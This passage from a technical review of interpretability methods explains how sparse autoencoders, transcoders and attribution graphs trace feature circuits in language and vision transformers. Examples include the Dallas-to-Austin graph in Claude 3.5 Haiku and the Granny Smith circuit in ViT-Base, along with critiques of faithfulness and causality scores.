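To look for a feature at another layer or epoch, they used two tests. One applied the original SAE to the new vectors and checked whether the feature ranked the images in a similar order. The other looked for the feature with the most similar ranking in an SAE trained on the new vectors. The similarity score was the higher of the two rank correlations:

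$$\max\Big(\rho(z_k, z_k^{\text{same SAE}}),\ \max_j \rho(z_k, z_j^{\text{new SAE}})\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ lists the feature's strengths on all the test images. A feature counted as migrating if the centre of its similarity scores moved by more than one layer.

Most migration happened early in training and went towards shallower layers. Where it was strongest, features moved by about 2.5 layers on average. No more than 4% of features from any layer and epoch moved towards deeper layers. The deeper layers settled first. This may mean that a deep layer learns to detect something early in training, and shallower layers later take over part of the detection. Features also became more specific. In the first epoch's sample, 8% of active features responded mainly to one ImageNet class, compared with 33% in the last epoch's.

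The study covers only class tokens, so features in image patches may behave differently. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they use to score similarity is sensitive to ties, and SAE features produce long runs of tied zeros in the rankings because they are inactive on most images. Picking the best of 960 candidates will also produce some similarity by chance. Repeating the analysis with new training runs and with patch tokens would show how general the pattern is.

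Research on language models also suggests that the choice of measure matters. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched features one to one between training checkpoints of two Pythia models, using the correlation of their activity. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and 73% of these in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present after the first 1% of training. By then, their patterns of activity were already close to the final ones but their decoder directions were not, so matching by direction would have missed most of that continuity. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) avoids the matching step by training a crosscoder on several checkpoints at once.

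### Matches without causes

None of these methods can establish that an earlier feature causes a later one. A feature for wheels and a later one for handlebars could be active on nearly the same patches because both depend on an even earlier feature for bicycles. Their correlation would be high even if the wheel feature had no effect on the handlebar feature. Similar directions don't establish causation either, because a layer can cancel an existing component and write a similar one from information that attention brought in from another patch.

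Balcells and colleagues compared their measures with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Pairs with higher similarity showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. Ablation can also miss a real cause. If two earlier features can each activate a later one, removing either alone may change nothing.

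## How are features joined into a causal path from input to answer?

To find out whether a wheel feature helps activate a later handlebar feature, researchers change the wheel feature, run the rest of the network and see whether the handlebar feature changes. If it does, they add an arrow to the circuit from the wheel feature to the handlebar feature.

If 500 features are active on each of 50 tokens in each of 12 layers, one input has 300,000 active features and about 40 billion pairs in which one feature could affect the other. That is too many to test one by one, so researchers need quick ways to estimate the effects, and they usually hold some parts of the network fixed.

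### Ablation and patching

Besides ablating a feature, researchers can patch it, which means giving it the value it has on a second input, chosen to differ from the original in one respect. Let $m$ measure the network's answer, let $x$ be the original input and let $x'$ be the second one. The effect of patching activation $a$ is

$$m\big(x \mid a \text{ set to } a(x')\big) - m(x).$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The teacher" with "is" or "are". Here $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and the second input is "The teachers". If setting a feature to its value for "teachers" raises $m$, the feature influences the choice of verb.

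For the fish classifier, the second input could be the same photograph with the angler's hand edited out. Patching a feature then changes only the part of its contribution that depends on the hand, whereas ablating it removes the whole contribution. But if the edit also removes the hand's shadow, some of the features with large effects may respond to the shadow rather than the hand.

Testing every combination of components would be ideal but is impractical, because even 20 components have more than a million combinations. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a common compromise. Researchers patch each component alone, rank the components by effect, and keep just enough of the top-ranked ones to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

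### The gradient shortcut

Patching 300,000 features one at a time takes 300,000 runs of the network. Attribution patching uses gradients to make a rough estimate of every patch's effect on $m$ at once. The gradient of $m$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, which training also uses to adjust the weights, computes this rate for every activation. Attribution patching then estimates each effect by multiplying the rate by the change that the patch would make to the activation.

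The same idea works for an arrow. The estimated effect of $u$ on $m$ through $d$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u_0),$$

where $u_0$ is a baseline, such as zero or the value of $u$ on a second input. This estimates how much $m$ would fall if $u$ dropped to its baseline and only $d$ passed on the change.

Suppose $m = 3d$ and $d = \text{ReLU}(2u-2)$, and $u$ falls from 1.5 to 0.5. At the start, $d$ is 1 and $m$ is 3. A small change in $u$ there changes $d$ by twice as much, and $m$ changes three times as much as $d$, so the shortcut gives a fall in $m$ of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. But when $u$ is 0.5, $2u-2$ is −1, so $d$ and $m$ are both zero, and $m$ has fallen by only 3. The shortcut gives too large a change because it applies the starting rate to the whole fall in $u$, while $d$ reaches zero halfway, at $u = 1$, and stays there.

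The shortcut can also miss an effect completely. If $u$ starts at 0.5 and rises to 1.5, the gradient at the start is zero, so the estimate is zero, although $m$ rises by 3.

Integrated gradients reduce these errors by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues used ten points, which in the example would be 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.4. The gradient is 6 at the four points above 1 and zero at the rest, so the estimate is 2.4, much closer to 3. In the language model they tested, the one-point shortcut was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

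Arrows between distant features also need to be corrected for effects that other arrows already represent. Suppose raising a feature in layer 5 by one unit raises a feature in layer 6 by five units, and three of those five come through an MLP feature in between. The circuit already has arrows into and out of the MLP feature, so the direct arrow should represent only the other two units.

### Sparse feature circuits

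Marks and colleagues used these estimates to trace circuits in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They also kept each SAE's reconstruction error, which made up between 1% and 15% of the variance. Including the errors keeps the model's computation unchanged, and each error becomes a node in the circuit, connected by arrows like any other. Nobody can label an error node, because it contains whatever the SAE missed. Without these nodes, the circuit would look easier to understand but would describe a different model.

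The researchers estimated each node's effect over many pairs of sentences and discarded the nodes whose effects fell below a threshold. They then did the same for the arrows.

One of their circuits is for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Early features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. One path runs from them to features that promote matching verb forms. Another path uses features that detect the boundary of the relative clause to move this information to the end of the clause. The circuit overlaps substantially with the one for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". It has 86 nodes, few enough for people to label, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on this task depends on nodes that the researchers discarded.

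Marks and colleagues also automated the process, grouping similar predictions and tracing a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, where the next word was "to", the circuit contained two mechanisms for what looked like a single behaviour. One feature promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the objects of verbs or prepositions.

### Why SAEs are not enough for an MLP block

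In these circuits, an arrow through an MLP block describes how the block behaves only on the inputs the researchers used. An SAE feature usually depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the gradient between a feature before the block and one after it varies with the input. In the ReLU example, the connection between $u$ and $m$ has strength 6 when $u$ is above 1 and zero when it is below.

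*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a case where patching on one input reveals that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain feature after the block. Patching on that input doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs would give a more general answer but would not explain what happens on any single input.

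Their solution is to replace the block with a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input. Its encoder and decoder work like those of an SAE, but the training target is different. If $x$ is the block's input, $\text{TC}(x)$ the transcoder's output and $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder performs the block's computation using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons.

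An earlier transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder row. Only the strength depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.8, a surname feature with a strength of 5 adds 4 to the later feature's score, and one with a strength of 1 adds 0.8. Other features also contribute, and the total determines whether the later feature becomes active. To trace a path, researchers start from one feature, find the largest contributions to it, and repeat the search for each contributor.

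Researchers can also use the weights to guess what a feature responds to before looking at examples. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of a feature in GPT-2 small by the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" scored highest, which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames. A vision transformer has no vocabulary, but one could do the same with the linear map that turns pixels into patch tokens. The result would be a 16 by 16 picture of the pixels that most directly activate the feature, excluding anything attention brings in from other patches.

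Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can appear again and again along a path. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

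$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}\,a^k.$$

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer. A shorter path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break it. But if the model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the CLT's graph hides that process.

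CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they need a decoder matrix for every pair of reading and writing layers, or 666 matrices for a 36-layer model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) made training faster and improved how a CLT divides its active features among layers. The usual TopK rule would give each of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B-Base ten active features per token. The new method instead sets a total of 360 per token and keeps the features with the largest overall output, whatever their layer. The middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct, received more features. Layer 16 had about 14 per token, and the last layer had about one.

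This reduced the unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, but it improved the graphs more. Over 100 prompts, the share of influence that travelled from input to output entirely through features rose from 57.7% to 61.7%. The remaining 38% still passed through at least one error node.

CLTs also exist for image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer performs nearly as well as before when CLTs replace only its late MLP blocks, but worse when they replace the blocks in every layer for all tokens.

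### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They then replaced each model's MLP blocks with its CLT. The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

To match the original model more closely on a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They add back the reconstruction error at every layer and token. They also hold two things at their values from the original model's run on that prompt: the attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each head mixes information from different tokens, and the divisors that rescale each vector. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This matching output is not evidence that the original uses the same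 mechanism, because the researchers built the local model to match.

With these values fixed, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature and the next. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from its decoder vectors to the encoder row of $t$, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The raw score of a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. If they are 3, 1 and −1.5, the score is 2.5, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

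These values are exact for the local model because there is no nonlinearity between the two ends of an arrow. Changing a feature may still have a different effect in the original model.

The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune the graph, the researchers ignore the arrows' signs and rescale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If an output gets ¾ of its input from feature B, and B gets ½ of its input from feature A, the path from A through B has an influence of ⅜. With the rescaled arrows in a matrix $\hat{A}$, the influence over paths of every length is

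$$\hat{A}+\hat{A}^2+\hat{A}^3+\cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1}-I.$$

The researchers keep the nodes and arrows that most influence the output and prune the rest. For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55.

Ranking features by ablating them one at a time works less well for CLTs, because other features can often compensate. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), only about 185 features per circuit in Gemma 2 2B, on average, had any effect when ablated individually. The ablation method therefore ranked the rest at random, and gradient-based rankings produced better large circuits.

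Researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles. In one prompt, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features for the word "digital" were active, each for different spellings or contexts. Only the letter D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one group. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all their cases, so someone else might group the same features differently.

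The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as expected. They often set a feature to the negative of its usual value, which is a stronger change than ablation. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during these tests, so the results leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

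### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a CLT with 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

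In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate a group of features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside this two-step reasoning.

Researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "Austin" features weakened, the features for naming a capital changed little, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and saying "Austin", but the Texas features stayed about the same. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

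They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not U.S. states, though some needed stronger activation.

The swap is better evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but very few would make it name the inserted state's capital. The swap shows that the model can use its state features to choose a capital. It is harder to tell how much the original answer depended on those features rather than on the shortcut, because pushing the Texas features below zero may also override the shortcut.

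Some of the other effects were certain to match the graph, because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes in the model's answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one about Dallas.

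### Testing an intermediate step

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a software library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Hanna and Ameisen used it on five Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continues with "an", which fits the word "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active and lead to features that promote "an".

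The "accountant" features might also raise the score of "an" directly, without that intermediate step. To find out, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could respond, so the intermediate features matter. As a control, they strengthened randomly chosen features, and the model's answers did not improve. Researchers could use the same two tests on a proposed path from wheels to bicycles in an image classifier.

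### From one input to many

An attribution graph explains a single answer. To look for a more general mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could test features on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the approximate size of the answer. Another set works out the last digit, in which a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. Together, the two sets produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

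The features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how features add up their inputs. If two numbers contribute separately to a feature's raw score $h$, then

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both scores on the left exceed its threshold. At least one score on the right must then exceed the threshold too, which makes the feature active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect every sum of 5, and only those, in one step, and the model first needs features for particular combinations.

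The dot products between CLT features are the same for every input, so they might seem to provide a general circuit directly. But with millions of features, many pairs have large dot products even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ according to how the two are active on real text:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

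If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but also some real ones, such as those where one feature always prevents the other from becoming active.

### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs keep attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. In one example, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The fish classifier would have the same problem, because information from patches has to reach the class token through attention. A graph could trace the fish score to the finger patches without showing why the class token attended to them.

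Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. Before a head turns its scores into proportions, the score between two tokens is $x_q^{\top}W x_k$, where $x_q$ is the vector of the token that receives information, $x_k$ is that of the token it attends to, and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, gives

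$$\sum_i\sum_j f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top}W d_j,$$

plus terms for the biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, features that mark the name of an aunt or uncle were important on the "Sally" token. Kamath and colleagues removed these features only from the attention-score calculation in the heads that had carried the information. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

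Attention scores are hard to break down into pairs of features, one from each token, because there are so many pairs. If 50 features are active on each token, a single score has 2,500 pairs. Some of *Prisma*'s SAEs for image models have about 2,000 active features per token, which gives about 4 million pairs. A head's attention to one token also depends on the other tokens' scores, so explaining that token's score does not fully explain why the head attends to it more than to the others.

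Another drawback is that Kamath and colleagues had to go back to using SAEs, because information can travel between transcoder features several layers apart through an enormous number of sequences of attention heads. Having SAE features at every layer breaks these routes into single steps, but the connections through MLP blocks then depend on the input again.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the complexity by looking for a few interpretable groups of directions in the space that queries and keys share. An attention head's score for two tokens is high when their features align within one of these groups.

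Draye and colleagues continue a model's training with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The circuits for individual tasks then needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. However, these circuits describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may have reached its answers differently despite the similar loss.

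Work on images still mostly has to leave out how attention patterns are computed. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to an image generator and keeps its attention patterns fixed. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step, not a whole picture.

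## What does such a path look like in an image classifier?

For one photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the path runs from a feature for green, through features for round shapes and round fruit, to a feature for Granny Smiths. The example comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which labels a sample of the SAE features in ViT-Base, DINOv2 and CLIP and links the features into circuits.

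### Building a circuit backwards

ViT-Base turns a photograph into 197 tokens, far more than a typical prompt in circuit tracing on language models. A graph with a separate node for every feature on every token would be too large to read. The residual replacement model therefore averages each feature over all tokens, so a wheel feature is one node per layer instead of 197. It also skips the attention and MLP blocks and draws arrows straight from the features in one layer's residual stream to those in the next. Both shortcuts hide part of the computation. Each layer also has an extra node for its reconstruction error.

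The researchers estimated the arrows from gradients, much as Marks and colleagues had done for language models. They measured the answer as the score of the chosen class minus the average score of all classes, so a feature that raises every class's score equally has no effect on this measure. The baseline for each feature is its median activation across the dataset.

The search starts at the last layer, where it keeps the few features with the largest effect on the class score. It then works back to the first layer, keeping in each layer the features with the strongest arrows into those already chosen in the layer after it. Earlier methods ranked features by their total effect through all later features. Suppose feature A has an effect of 5 spread over 50 later features outside the circuit, and feature B has an effect of 2 that passes entirely through one feature in the circuit. The earlier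 ranking would select A, even though it has no arrows to later features in the circuit, while the backward search would select B.

Averaging over tokens also makes the search about 200 times faster, because it needs one backward pass per feature instead of one per feature and token. A circuit takes a few seconds to compute. Noise in the gradients was a harder problem. In vision transformers, it comes partly from attention and the steps that rescale vectors. To correct for it, the researchers used LibraGrad, which blocks or rescales some of the routes along which gradients flow back.

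### From green to Granny Smith

The apple's circuit has three features per layer, with layers numbered from 0. Features for green dominate from layer 0 to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 features for round fruit have replaced them. A feature in layer 9 is active only for Granny Smith apples. It continues to the last layer, where it has the most influence on the class score.

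The researchers also compared the arrows with the directions of the features. Between most layers, the strongest arrow joined the two features with the most similar directions, which means much of the path consists of features that the residual stream carries forward. In one of the three exceptions, two layer 3 features had arrows to the same layer 4 feature. Their directions had cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 with its direction, and their combined direction had a cosine of 0.62. The researchers conclude that the two build the layer 4 feature together, although another layer 3 feature matched its direction more closely, with a cosine of 0.68.

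The other exceptions were between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, where the error node appears to play a significant role. The Granny Smith feature first appears in the step from layer 8 to layer 9, and part of its input is not captured by any named feature. "Green and round make a Granny Smith" is therefore an incomplete account of the most important step. A swap like the one between Texas and California would test this account more directly. One could suppress the green features, activate red ones and see whether the classifier switches to a red fruit.

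Other circuits have a similar progression. In the circuit for a tabby cat, early features respond to fur texture and whiskers. Features for whiskers and an eye contribute to a cat's face feature in layer 9. That feature, along with layer 9 features for stripes and fur, contributes to the tabby feature in layer 10. In CLIP's circuit for a wall clock, early features respond to the background, and later ones respond to the numbers, the tick marks and finally the round clock.

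Two photographs of the same class may have different circuits. When the researchers compared circuits with 100 features per layer, circuits for photographs of the same class overlapped more in later layers than in early ones. Two photographs of apples may therefore activate the same late features through different early features. The researchers warn that averaging the circuits of a class would not necessarily give a meaningful circuit.

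### Curves and graffiti

The search can also start from a feature instead of a class score. One feature in layer 3 responds to the upper half of a curve. Its circuit begins with colour contrasts in layer 0, which feed a line feature in layer 1, which feeds a curve feature in layer 2. Lines and curves then combine in layer 3. InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons from contrasts and lines in much the same way, even though it is a convolutional network. The researchers were looking for this resemblance, so it is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than an unexpected match would be.

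Another circuit leads to a feature for the left side of an object. Features for narrow positions in the picture combine into features for broader positions, which contribute to the left-side feature along with an error node.

The freight car circuit shows a mistake in how the classifier recognizes freight cars. The freight car feature in the last layer draws on three features in the layer before, for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti doesn't make something a freight car, but it is common in ImageNet's photographs of them, just as fingers are common in its photographs of fish.

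The researchers traced one photograph for each of seven classes that earlier work had found to depend on misleading clues. Besides freight cars with graffiti, these included hummingbirds with bird feeders, koalas with eucalyptus and rackets with tennis courts. In each circuit, they picked out the misleading feature by hand and ablated it, then measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading clue. They used AUC, which for freight cars is the probability that a random photograph of a freight car gets a higher freight car score than a random photograph with graffiti but no freight car.

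| | Mean AUC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| SpuFix | 0.917 | 0.848 |

SpuFix, an earlier method, analyses all the training photographs of a class. Ablating a feature found in a single photograph gave about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is better evidence than the apple path provides, because the ablation changed the classifier's scores on other photographs as expected from the circuit.

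Accuracy on the seven classes would be a better test than overall accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so these classes account for only 350 of its 50,000 photographs. The classifier could become much worse at recognising freight cars and koalas with almost no change in overall accuracy. The researchers also knew in advance that these classes had misleading clues, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would find a clue that nobody knew about.

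### What the scores measure

The researchers scored their circuits on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit is kept. Causality measures the links inside the circuit. To calculate it, the researchers ablated the chosen features in one layer and took the average percentage by which the chosen features in later layers weakened.

| Circuit | Faithfulness: ViT-Base | DINOv2 | CLIP | Causality: ViT-Base | DINOv2 | CLIP |
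|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% | – | – | – |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% | – | – | – |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The researchers tested circuits of 11 sizes, from no features to all of them, and each of these figures is the area under the resulting curve. They limited each score to between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out features that count against the class.

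The results for random neurons suggest that large circuits dominate the average. If the horizontal axis is the share of features kept, sizes from 50% to 100% take up half of it. A circuit that retains nothing at 50% and everything at 100% would then score 25%, almost exactly the score of random neurons. By the same calculation, a circuit that retains nothing at 2% and everything at 5% would score 96.5%, higher than any faithfulness figure in the table.

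The apple path is much smaller than that. At least one of the dictionaries has more than 3,000 features, so three features are about 0.1% of it. Circuits of that size contribute only about a thousandth of the faithfulness score. The 94.1% is good evidence that the method ranks features well, but not that three features per layer account for 94% of the "Granny Smith" score.

Features clearly did better than neurons, though against the same weak baseline as in the interpretability ratings. In ViT-Base, the gradient correction also raised faithfulness from 26.3% to 61.4% for neurons and from 74.2% to 94.1% for features.

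A causality score of 54% means that ablating the chosen features in one layer weakened the chosen features in later layers by about half, again averaged over circuit sizes. Random features scored about a third, so the selection added roughly 20 percentage points. The researchers did not calculate causality for neurons because the percentage makes little sense when activations can be negative.

A circuit can consist of real causal links and still miss much of what determines the class. The researchers also tested Cross-Layer Attribution, which chooses features by their effect on other layers instead of on the class score. Its causality scores, 57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1%, were as high as those of the class-score method or slightly higher, but its faithfulness was only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%.

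A third measure, completeness, concerns how much of the class score remains after the circuit is removed. Removing the selected features eliminated more than 99% of the score, but removing random features eliminated 78% to 90%, so completeness doesn't distinguish good circuits from random ones very well.

### Circuits without named features

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* uses CLTs to model the MLP blocks that the residual replacement model skips. On 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP with 32-pixel patches was 80.4% accurate. Accuracy was 80.9% when CLTs replaced the MLP blocks in every layer for the class token alone, and 68.9% when they did so for all tokens. In the class token test, the original MLP blocks still processed every patch, so most of the computation for recognising the picture was unchanged.

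The researchers then used the CLTs to estimate how much each layer's features contribute to later MLP outputs. If $c_i$ is the contribution from layer $i$ and $\hat{y}$ is the reconstructed output, the layer's share is

$$\frac{c_i \cdot \hat{y}}{\|\hat{y}\|^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and a layer whose contribution opposes the total has a negative share. Most of the output for patch tokens came from features in the same layer, while the output for the class token came from many layers.

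To check these shares, the researchers changed the reconstruction of the last MLP block's output. Removing the contribution of the highest-ranked layer lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four of the 12 layers left it at 80.6%. The ranking therefore matters on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures, the two changes gave almost the same accuracy, 59.7% and 60.0%. The method also ranks only layers, so it doesn't identify anything as specific as a wheel or an apple.

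In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) trace circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks in ViT-Base and CLIP, rather than named features. For each photograph, they use a second version in which an image generator has replaced the object with plausible background. They send activations from the second version through one connection at a time, and remove the connection from the circuit if the class score barely changes. They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods, and they used one circuit to help CLIP resist misleading text written on a picture. Such a circuit can show which heads pass on information about a zebra, but not whether that information concerns its stripes or its shape.

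### From concrete things to abstract words

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces named features through transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract words, such as a face with fire for "angry". Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. That is a much smaller loss than with the CLTs, but these transcoders had eight times as many active features per token, and icons are simpler than photographs.

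For each of 3,000 icons, Ding and colleagues traced the score for the correct word back through the network, following only positive contributions. The resulting circuits averaged 162 features and ranged from 16 to 643. Features for colours and shapes had the most influence in every layer, but the shares for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. One path to the word "merry" went through a feature labelled "snowflake" and "white". When an icon contained the written word, CLIP's paths often moved from shapes to text. This pattern was weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

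The labels may make these paths look tidier than they are. A language model listed words for things visible in the icons, and each feature was labeled with the words that best matched its activity. But a word was used only if the thing it named was present in the icon under study. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would be labeled "red" in an icon without circles, which hides that the feature is polysemantic.

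Human judges found a specific relationship between a feature's label and the abstract word in 74.6% of the links that a majority could classify, compared with 22.9% when the researchers mismatched the words. But the possible labels for "angry" came from icons for "angry", so even an irrelevant feature would probably get a related label. A stricter comparison would use random features from the same icons, labelled in the same way.

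The researchers also added noise to the features with the most influence. At the highest noise level, the log probability of the correct word fell by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit received noise. Adding noise to the same number of random features outside the circuit changed it by less than 0.006. But about 95% of features are inactive on any given icon, so most of the random ones were probably inactive, and equally active features would make a better control.

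In another test, they kept only the circuit and ablated everything else. This preserved no more of the score than keeping a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought the score back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. Restoring them did not help when random features replaced the circuit, so the circuit was necessary but not sufficient. If the percentages refer to all 589,824 features, 4% is about 23,600, which is roughly 145 times the size of an average circuit and most of the features active on an icon.

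### Models that answer in words

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which answers questions about images. An image encoder reduces each picture to 256 tokens, which a language model then processes together with the text. The paper uses a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP blocks, so its paths begin after the image encoder.

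Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the model continues with "Mars". In the graph, features for a planet's appearance lead to more specific features that combine the appearance of Mars with the word. The picture also activates features for space shuttles, although it doesn't contain one. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual Mars features and activated the Earth features from another picture's circuit, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. As in the experiment with Texas and California, this swap is better evidence than suppression alone. However, they ran the experiment on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, not on the original.

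The researchers also traced a wrong answer, in which the model output "five" when shown a hand with six fingers. The graph linked visual features for a hand directly to features for the number five, and they found no feature for six. They suspect that the encoder did not represent the extra finger strongly enough, but they cannot confirm this from the graph because it does not include the encoder.

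Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, grouped the features by hand and did not evaluate the circuits quantitatively. Calculating what activates the about 1,000 features in a single graph took 20 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

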